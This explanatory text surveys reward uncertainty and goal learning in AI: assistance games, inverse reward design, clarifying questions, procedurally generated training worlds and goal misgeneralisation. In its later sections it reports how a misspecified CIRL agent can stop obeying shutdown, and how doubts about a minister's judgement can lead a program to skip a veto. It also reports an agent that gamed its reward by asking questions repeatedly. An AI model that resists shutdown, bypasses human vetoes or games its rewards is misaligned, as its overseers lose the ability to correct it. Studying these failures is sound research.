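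Suppose a government tells a program to "secure the valley", which could mean driving out a militia or protecting the villages. The program assigns the two goals equal probability. It can recommend an assault, a truce or patrols, or it can first ask the minister which goal is meant and lose 1 point for the delay.

| Plan | Worth if the goal is to drive out the militia | Worth if the goal is to protect the villages | Average |
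|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Truce | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Patrols | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then follow a reliable answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ask, then follow an answer that is right 60% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program that acted on one best guess would choose either the assault or the truce, for an average of 0. Patrols have an expected result of 2, and a reliable answer raises that to 10. The *value of information* is the expected improvement that an answer makes possible, in this case 8, so the program should ask if doing so lowers the result by less than 8. If the answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, the matching bold plan has an expected result of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, the same as patrols, so any reduction from asking leaves the program worse off. If asking lowers the result by 1, it is worthwhile only when the answer is right more than 65 per cent of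 the time.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal model, now known as an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more from what the human does.

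The objective in an assistance game is still fixed, because the robot always aims to maximise the human's reward and, in the 2016 definition, $\theta$ never changes. Goal-conditioned learning adds a visible goal to the state. An assistance game instead adds $\theta$, which the robot can't see, so the problem is a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent has to act on its beliefs about the state.

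In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise.

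The robot sees the human make two staples, so it rules out every value of $\theta$ from 1/3 upwards. The remaining values have a mean of 1/6. The robot can now make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the mean value of $\theta$, these are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting on the mean is optimal once the robot can learn nothing more about the reward.

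The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. Somebody with a $\theta$ of 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. A robot that saw two staples and expected people to choose as if they were alone would infer only that $\theta$ was below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 points but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

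The human's choice of two staples implies a mean $\theta$ of 1/6 if the human divides the range into thirds, but 1/4 if the human chooses as if alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action it sees. A robot with a wrong model of how people choose can therefore draw false conclusions from accurate observations.

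### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a reward function that somebody has written down, treating it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Diplomats wrote the Libya resolution as Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, so on this view it is good evidence of what they wanted there and weaker evidence of what they wanted in Tripoli.

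The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the training environment. If $w$ is the list of intended weights and $\tilde w$ the list that the designer wrote, the probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{\top}\phi \mid \tilde w\,]\big).$$

Here $\phi$ counts features of the path the robot takes when it follows $\tilde w$ in training, such as the squares of grass it crosses. A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into beliefs about $w$.

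Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of −1 for each square of grass, but the robot initially thinks the designer was equally likely to want −1 or +1. In training, the robot crosses no grass with a weight of −1 and would cross four squares with +1. If the designer dislikes grass, these two paths are worth 0 and −4, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability that the designer writes −1 is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98 per cent. If the designer likes grass, that probability is 2 per cent. After the update, the robot is therefore 98 per cent sure that the designer dislikes grass.

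If the training map contained no lava, every weight on lava would have produced the same path. The lava weight in the written reward is therefore not evidence of how good or bad lava is, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

In simulations with lava on 5 per cent of the test map, robots that made this update and then planned cautiously avoided lava better than robots that took the written reward literally. The update also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot had more trouble inferring the intended reward, and how uncertain to be about it, from squares that were already sorted.

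### Averages, worst cases and inaction

The robot's caution in these tests came from how it used its beliefs. Suppose crossing lava is a short cut, and the robot thinks its weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward drives through to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging in this way amounts to planning with the mean reward function, which ignores how uncertain the robot is. They therefore choose the path, $\xi$, that does best under the least favourable of the candidate weights:

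$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

This worst-case rule takes the lava's weight to be −10, so the agent goes around it. But the rule ignores how likely each candidate is. In the valley, it rejects the assault if there is any chance, however small, that the government wants to protect the villages.

| Probability that the goal is to drive out the militia | Average worth of the assault | Choice by average | Choice by worst case |
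|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Patrols | Patrols |
| 90% | 8 | Assault | Patrols |
| 99% | 9.8 | Assault | Patrols |

With enough candidate reward functions, every action looks terrible under at least one of them, and the agent does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a variant that prefers actions whose reward varies little between candidates. This variant also favours inaction if doing nothing scores the same under all of them.

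Whether it does depends on where the designer sets the zero point. Adding a constant to a candidate reward never changes which action is best on average, but it can change which one has the best worst case. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to 0 under every candidate, an unsure robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by using typical behaviour in training as the reference point, probably because their test maps resembled the training map.

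Treating inaction as neutral can be a serious mistake. In April 1994, two weeks after the genocide in Rwanda began, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to about 270. A program that scored not intervening as 0 under every reading of the force's mandate would not have counted the harm of leaving people to be killed.

A less extreme rule is to judge each plan by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. The program would then choose the assault once it was more than 96 per cent sure of the goal. Another is to minimise the program's largest regret, which counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Some researchers use this rule to select training tasks. No fact about the government's goal determines how cautious the program should be, so somebody has to decide that as well.

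### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, a block-building computer game. Only the human sees the blueprint. A grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten block types allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct action, such as placing the right block, earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

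With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong. The best of several modified versions of PPO built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero's tree search. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it knows the rules and the win condition, whereas the assistant knows neither the blueprint nor what the human will do next. Its network therefore predicts both. Each simulated line of play samples a human action, and the program averages the reward over the predicted goals:

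$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, $h$ is the history so far, and $h'$ is the history after both have acted. If the network assigns a 70 per cent probability that a position needs a stone block, placing one there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better by waiting until the human's work provides more evidence.

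During training, a simulated human replaced real players. Simulated humans that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way developers train language models before RLHF.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated human needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
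|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict builders' actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Trained further to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison did not include full RLHF, partly because people would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. The results therefore don't show that assistance games do better than RLHF.

Sixteen people also built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They placed and broke fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

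Every participant had a complete blueprint, and the training program used blueprints to score the assistant's work. An assistant for peace negotiators would need many examples of complete settlements that governments wanted and a realistic model of how governments reveal what they want.

### Questions in plain language

Nobody can list every goal a person might express in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that has a language model write several guesses at what the user wants and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant could act after each answer. It asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

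In a test of household tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, since a correction can supply the same information. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

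REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can ask too few. Suppose that in the valley each question takes 0.4 points off the score and each answer is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Asking one question would give the program 1.6 points on average, less than the 2 from sending patrols, so REVOIR would not ask. But asking two would give it 2.16, because it could act boldly when the answers agreed and send patrols when they didn't.

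The tests also used simulated users, which can be misleadingly cooperative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user responded by revealing another part of the hidden goal. The remedy was to train the agent with a stricter simulated user.

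Even when a human and an assistant cooperate perfectly, they face a difficult computing problem. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the assistant sees the human's action but not the preference behind it. Their algorithms, one for each player, eventually earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless some problems that computer scientists believe are hard turn out to be easy. The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, provided the whole sequence is fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn when preferences can react to its behaviour, as Bob's did to his recommender system.

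### When nobody has the answer

All these methods assume that one of the candidate rewards is true, or close to it, and that someone's behaviour reveals which one. If the true reward isn't among the candidates, the agent can become confident in a wrong one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this can remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. The agent obeys because it treats the instruction as evidence that its plan is bad, but if every candidate reward rates the plan highly, it will still favour the plan after receiving the instruction.

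Doubts about the human's judgement have a similar effect. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with a probability of 90 per cent and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 8 on average. Letting a minister veto the plan is worth 9 if the minister always judges correctly, but only 7 if the minister judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. In the second case, the program expects to do better by going ahead without asking.

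In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to the assistant, because she may choose differently each time. A minister who cannot rank two treaties would then look like one who makes mistakes, and the assistant would have less reason to defer to her.

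One proposal is to drop the completeness axiom, so that the assistant can represent a person's preferences as incomplete. For example, an assistant helping a minister choose a treaty could keep several utility functions and discard any treaty that another treaty Pareto-dominates. It would then return the rest to her, without choosing between treaties that her preferences leave unranked.

Asking may not fill these gaps either. The value of 9 for a reliable answer in the valley depends on the minister having had a goal before the program asked. If she makes up her mind while answering, her choice may depend on whether the program asks about the militia or the villages first. The program would then help set the objective but record her answer as a goal she already had.

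If two ministers want different things, both can answer truthfully, one naming the militia and the other the villages. A program that assumes a single goal will treat their answers as conflicting reports of that goal and go back to giving each a 50 per cent probability. It will then recommend patrols, and asking more questions will not help, because neither minister was mistaken.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different rewards, whose total the robot tries to maximise. Results from voting theory suggest that people may then have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose a minister values a week's work on a clinic at 10 points, on a road at 7 and on a barracks at 0. His colleagues don't support the clinic, so he works on the road to keep the robot from choosing the barracks. He gives up 3 points for every week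 he works, but gains 7 for every week the robot works on the road instead of the barracks.

In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their real preferences if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. In this example, the ministers would have to do more than 70 per cent of the work, leaving a fairly small part for the program. The program also still adds up the ministers' rewards, so somebody has to decide how to compare one minister's reward with another's.

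Another approach is to increase the user's influence over what happens next, without inferring a reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to do this, for instance by writing routine code and leaving the important decisions open. In a user study, programmers preferred it to a baseline assistant 78 per cent of the time. This approach could suit a minister who hasn't yet decided what she wants, because it preserves her options. But if her colleague wants the opposite, giving her more influence over the valley may leave him with less.

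## Training on procedurally generated goals

A designer can prepare an agent for goals that nobody has named yet by training it on huge numbers of tasks that a program invents. Generating tasks this way is called *procedural generation*, and many video games use it to build their levels. An agent that has practised on enough different goals may be able to pursue a new one at the first attempt. In an assistance game, by contrast, the agent tries to discover the one goal that a person already has.

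DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), set the pattern for later work of this kind. It places up to three players in a simulated 3D world with ramps, raised floors and movable objects in three colours and four shapes. Each player sees the world from its own position, can carry objects, and has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

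### Goals made of predicates

A *predicate* is a statement about the world that a program can check, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". XLand has about 200 of them, formed from the relations near, on, seeing and holding, and their negations. A goal consists of options joined by "or", and each option consists of predicates joined by "and". For example, a goal might require a player to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it.

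Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The reward for goal $g$ at each step is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s).$$

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only when all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 when at least one option is satisfied. Every episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the return, ignoring discounting, is the number of steps during which the goal holds. A player that needs 300 steps to satisfy its goal and then keeps it satisfied scores 600. Each player knows its own goal but cannot see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the scene whether it has succeeded.

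With up to three options of three predicates each, there are more than $10^{18}$ goals and $10^{37}$ two-player games. These counts overstate the variety, because holding a yellow sphere and holding a purple one are different goals that need the same skill.

Each player in XLand has its own goal, so an agent can't assume, as a chess program can, that its opponent wants the opposite result. Stooke and colleagues measure a game's *competitiveness* by taking every combination of true and false predicates in which at least one player earns a reward and calculating the share in which another player does not. If one player must hold the yellow sphere and the other must be near the yellow pyramid, the first can succeed alone, the second can succeed alone, or both can succeed, so the competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek scores 1, and a game in which both players have the same goal scores 0. The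 measure doesn't account for how hard each combination is to bring about, but it covers the range between pure rivalry and pure cooperation, where most wars and negotiations fall.

### Three loops of training

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore nested three processes that operate over seconds, hours and days.

Every few seconds, reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's network to raise the agent's return on its current tasks. The network also predicts how much reward the agent would get by focusing on each of the goal's options. In one episode, an agent was about to carry a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The agent instead put the pyramid near the sphere, which also satisfied the goal.

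Over hours of training, *dynamic task generation* changes which tasks the agent practises. The program proposes a task and estimates how useful it is by running ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control player that acts at random. The table applies example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues to four invented tasks.

| Agent's scores in ten episodes | Random player's average | Decision |
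|---|---|---|
| 500 to 700 | 0 | Reject, because the agent already does well |
| 0 in all ten | 0 | Reject, because the agent is no better than chance |
| 100 to 300 | 60 | Reject, because random play earns 5 or more |
| 20 to 200 | 0 | Accept |

Thresholds that work well early in an agent's training may work badly later, so a population of agents trains at once, each with its own thresholds. When one agent outperforms another, the program replaces the weaker agent's network and thresholds with copies of the better agent's, then slightly alters the copied thresholds.

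Training ran through five generations of agents, each replacing the last over a period of days. Each new population began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which also joined the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for satisfying their goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again. This encouraged them to handle objects, which the ordinary reward discourages because an agent that cannot see its score risks losing reward whenever it moves something.

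### A score that moves

Agents are hard to compare across such different games. One goal may allow a score of 890 and another only 50, so an average would mostly reflect the games with high maximum scores. It could also hide complete failure in a small share of the games.

Stooke and colleagues use a *normalised score*, which is an agent's score in a game divided by the best score that any mixture of known agents can guarantee against the least favourable co-players in the pool. If that benchmark is 300 and the agent gets 240, its normalised score is 80 per cent. If a later generation raises the benchmark to 400, a score of 240 gives a normalised score of 60 per cent.

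The program then computes percentiles of each agent's normalised scores across the games. An agent's 10th percentile, for instance, is a score that it reaches or exceeds in about nine games out of ten. One agent counts as better than another only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more.

| Agent | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
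|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 110% |

A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other. The comparison stops at the 50th percentile, so an agent that excels in 40 per cent of games and scores nothing in the rest gets 0 at every percentile compared. This cutoff is a design choice that favours broad ability.

Stooke and colleagues say that their aims, such as few complete failures and wide competence, do not determine a full ranking of agents. The population could continue with agents A and C unranked. At the end of a generation, however, they had to choose one agent to teach the next, which required a complete ranking. From the third generation onwards, they chose the agent with the highest 10th-percentile score.

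### Is there no fixed objective?

The moving benchmark, Stooke and colleagues say, resembles theoretical results showing that multi-agent problems cannot have a fixed objective, because finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem. They cite Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, who start from the fact that an agent's strength depends on whom it plays. If $\phi(v,w)$ is the result of agent $v$ against agent $w$ in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an absolute measure of strength is the worst result against any possible opponent:

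$$f(v) = \min_{w} \phi(v,w).$$

No agent can play every opponent, so in practice a finite set of evaluators stands in for them. An agent's worst result can therefore fall when someone discovers a new opponent, even though the agent has not changed. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper's worst result against rock and paper is 0, a draw. Adding scissors to the evaluators lowers it to −1.

During training, a small improvement against one opponent can make an agent worse against another. This would never happen if skill fell exactly on a single scale, as chess ratings assume. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, practice against rock makes an agent play more paper, which makes it worse against scissors. Garnelo and colleagues therefore recommend varied opponents in both training and evaluation.

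Their argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the XLand paper. The formula for $f$ is a fixed objective, and only the estimate of it changes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the rules never change, and a player who mixes the three moves equally has a worst average result of 0 whatever anyone discovers. A general who cannot test a plan against every possible enemy has the same difficulty measuring how good the plan is. If the government has also never decided what would count as success, simulating more enemies won't help with that.

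The worst-case measure is also less suitable when the game is not zero-sum. The most damaging opponent may then be one that ruins itself to do harm, and a program preparing only for that opponent would gain little by offering a truce.

### What the XLand agents could do

The final agent trained on 700,000 games. It was then tested on 11,746 tasks that had not appeared in training. These tasks were 1,678 combinations of a game and a world, each with seven different co-players.

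The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks. According to Stooke and colleagues, no human could have earned any in the remaining 5 per cent. Nearly all of those tasks required another player to hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the agent could not force.

The new agent's median normalised score was 112 per cent, meaning that it beat the benchmark by at least 12 per cent in half the games. The benchmark was a fixed set of older agents, so a score above 100 per cent is possible and does not imply that the agent played better than a perfect player or a human. The agent's 10th percentile score was 82 per cent, up from 23 per cent after the second generation.

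Dynamic task generation mattered most. Removing it lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65 per cent in a separate comparison. Removing the population training lowered the score by about 20 per cent, and using a simpler network lowered it by roughly another 30 per cent.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. On these, the agent's goal was satisfied for an average of 585 of the 900 steps. In one task, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the black and yellow ones but those two were apart. It shuffled the cubes for about 50 seconds, found an arrangement that worked, and stopped. It did less well in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players hold coloured spheres. Holding the purple sphere would have beaten an opponent that always went for the yellow one, but the agent took the yellow sphere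 away from the opponent instead. This earned reward, but it suggests that the agent had not worked out the cycle of which colour beats which.

In another test, the agent could complete its goal with either of two spheres, but the other player needed one of them. Later versions of the agent increasingly left that sphere alone, though this did not raise their average score. Such restraint would be useful in a negotiator, but nobody knows whether the agent would still show it in a setting unlike XLand.

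### Hidden rules and new bodies

In XLand, the laws of the world are the same in every task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) adds *production rules* that vary between tasks, and DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover some of them. Under a production rule, certain objects vanish and others appear when a condition is met. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The designer can hide an entire rule from the agent, one of its objects, or the relation that triggers it.

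AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and none is in sight, AdA can use its first attempt to find out which objects combine to make one and the next to combine them quickly. Its network weights don't change during the test. It learned how to experiment during training, an approach researchers call *meta-reinforcement learning*. On unfamiliar tasks, AdA adapted on a similar timescale to trained human players.

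AdA had to learn how the world worked, but it was always given the goal. Unlike the original XLand agents, it also received its previous reward as an input at every step, including during testing. Its trial and error in a new task therefore still relied on an immediate signal of success, which a government trying out a policy doesn't have.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a project from the University of Oxford, varies the agent's body and surroundings far more than its goal. The project generated tens of millions of two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. One scene may contain a walking robot and another a pinball machine. In every scene, the agent gets +1 when a green shape touches a blue one and −1 if the green shape touches a red one, plus a small reward for bringing green and blue closer together.

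Many random scenes are trivial or impossible, so the program favours scenes with a high *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the scene. Learnability is 0.25 for a scene that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one that it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one that it always or never solves.

Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 human-designed scenes that it had not trained on. It solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium-sized ones at the first attempt. Progress on the largest scenes was slow and uneven, partly because more of the random training scenes of that size seem to have been impossible to solve. Further training on a single hard scene worked better when it started from this agent than from scratch, and it solved some scenes that ordinary training could not. LEO, the 2026 agent that practised 512 goals in Craftax, had similarly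 uneven results.

### Choosing worlds by regret

These projects all need a rule for deciding what the agent should practise next. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) treat this choice as a separate problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They begin with an *underspecified environment*, in which the designer fully specifies the objective but leaves some features of the world open, such as the positions of walls.

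The simplest rule, *domain randomisation*, sets the world's open features at random. Under a harsher rule, a program called the *teacher* searches for worlds in which the agent scores as little as possible. Dennis and colleagues prefer *minimax regret*, which minimises the agent's largest regret. Regret here is the gap between the agent's score in a world and the best possible score there.

The next table compares a policy that walks straight towards the target with one that searches around walls. Eighty per cent of the random worlds are open fields, 10 per cent are mazes and 10 per cent have a wall that seals off the target.

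| Policy | Open field | Maze | Sealed target | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Search | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.2 |

The straight policy has the higher average score, although it fails in every maze. The two policies have the same lowest score because no policy can reach a target that is sealed off. Only the regret rule selects the searching policy. Because that policy scores lower on average, the rule is a poor choice for somebody who knows that mazes will stay rare.

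Computing regret requires the best possible score, which is normally unknown. The method that Dennis and colleagues propose, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the *antagonist*. The teacher places the walls, the starting point and the target. The learner and the antagonist then each make several attempts, and the program calculates

$$\text{regret} \approx \max U(\text{antagonist}) - \text{average } U(\text{learner}),$$

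where $U$ is the score of an attempt. Training pushes the teacher and the antagonist to increase this number and the learner to reduce it. A sealed target gives a regret of 0, because both agents fail, so the teacher gains nothing by creating one. Reaching the target sooner earns more, so if the learner fails in both a short maze and a long one, the short maze gives the larger regret. The teacher therefore has a reason to offer the easiest task that the learner cannot yet do, and harder ones as the learner improves.

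The theoretical argument treats the teacher and the antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the learner. In any equilibrium where the pair is playing its best joint response, the minimax theorem implies that the learner's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues also prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that success always scores well above failure. Real training may never reach the equilibrium, and a weak antagonist makes the regret look smaller than it is.

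Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in two difficult layouts designed by people. PAIRED agents reached the target in 40 per cent of attempts in the first layout and 18 per cent in the second. Agents whose teacher only tried to lower their score reached it in 10 per cent of attempts in the first and never in the second. Agents trained on random layouts never reached it in either.

In a competitive game, the hardest map depends on the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which keeps a separate list of high-regret maps for each opponent. Suppose a fast attacker causes a regret of 5 on open ground and 6 in a maze, while an ambusher causes 6 on open ground and 0 in a maze. Open ground is the map with the higher average regret, and the attacker is the opponent with the higher average regret, but together they produce a regret of 5, less than the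 6 produced by two other pairings. MAESTRO applies to two-player zero-sum games, so it still relies on an opponent with the opposite goal.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Varied training can still leave out a difference that matters after training. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it trained on. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended, unlike overoptimisation, where the reward itself is faulty.

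The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. A program could generate as many levels as needed, but it always placed the coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on procedurally generated levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

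An agent can also pick up the coin by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 56 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Without the baseline, a reader might have concluded from the 59 per cent that the standard agent had partly learned the goal.

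Langosco and colleagues found similar failures elsewhere. One agent, rewarded for opening chests, was trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It is debatable whether this last choice was a mistake, since the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape.

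In CoinRun, the failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. However, a designer must already have noticed the problem to know which feature to vary.

### Minimax regret as a remedy

A teacher that looks for training levels where the agent has high regret might find the missing cases by itself. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyzed this idea theoretically and tested it in simple mazes.

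Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner of 99 out of 100 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner collects at least 99 per cent of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1 per cent of the best average may therefore produce this policy, which could fail almost everywhere once the cheese moves. A teacher that seeks high-regret mazes would then show only those with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the levels the teacher can choose.

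Current methods only approximate this. The simpler of the two tested keeps a list of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. Both use the agent's highest score so far on a level as an estimate of the best possible score there.

When training levels were sampled at random, agents in two of the three environments pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals. When ACCEL was given the exact best possible score for each level, it succeeded in all three environments even with one such level in 100,000.

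That exact score came from an algorithm that could solve the mazes, and such algorithms are rarely available for other tasks. With the ordinary estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in a game of keys and chests. The revealing levels in that game have few chests, and an agent seldom scores well on them by chance, so the program underestimates the best possible score and fails to detect the regret. If the training set contains no revealing levels, the teacher also needs a way to create them.

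Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the unusual levels, though they acknowledge that it may not be. In a maze, the reward can be defined as reaching the cheese, wherever it is. The reward is harder to define for a military program that has trained only on exercises in which the fastest advance also kills the fewest civilians. A teacher could construct a campaign in which the two aims conflict, but measuring regret there would require a score for the trade-off that divided Churchill and Eisenhower. Minimax regret can find the cases in which the objective matters most, but only if someone has specified the objective.

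Regrets must also be comparable in size across tasks. In a set of mazes they are, because they all measure the same reward. If the tasks have different goals, doubling the points for one goal doubles its regrets, and the teacher will spend more time on it. XLand avoids this by normalising scores, but this treats an equal share of the best known score as equally important in every game.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

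| Project | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | Goals, maps and co-players | Predicates, physics, 900-step episodes and the rule for reward |
| AdA | Also the rules for combining objects and the length of attempts | The language of goals, basic physics and the rule for reward |
| PAIRED's mazes | Walls, starting point and target position | Reaching the target |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors and obstacles | Green must touch blue and avoid red |

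Every XLand goal is a new combination of predicates from a fixed set, and the simulator can check whether the goal has been met. If the goal is included in the state, the whole collection of tasks is still one large MDP. The agent learned to handle goals it had never seen, which is an advance on a program that plays only chess, but each of those goals came with its own win condition.

A designer could extend the vocabulary of predicates to war. A good simulator could check "no troops are south of the line" and "every prisoner who wants to go home has gone". It could check "the settlement is fair" only if somebody supplied a test, such as a reward model, which would share the weaknesses of the judges it learned from. Generating more goals from the first two predicates would not teach the agent to reach a fair settlement.

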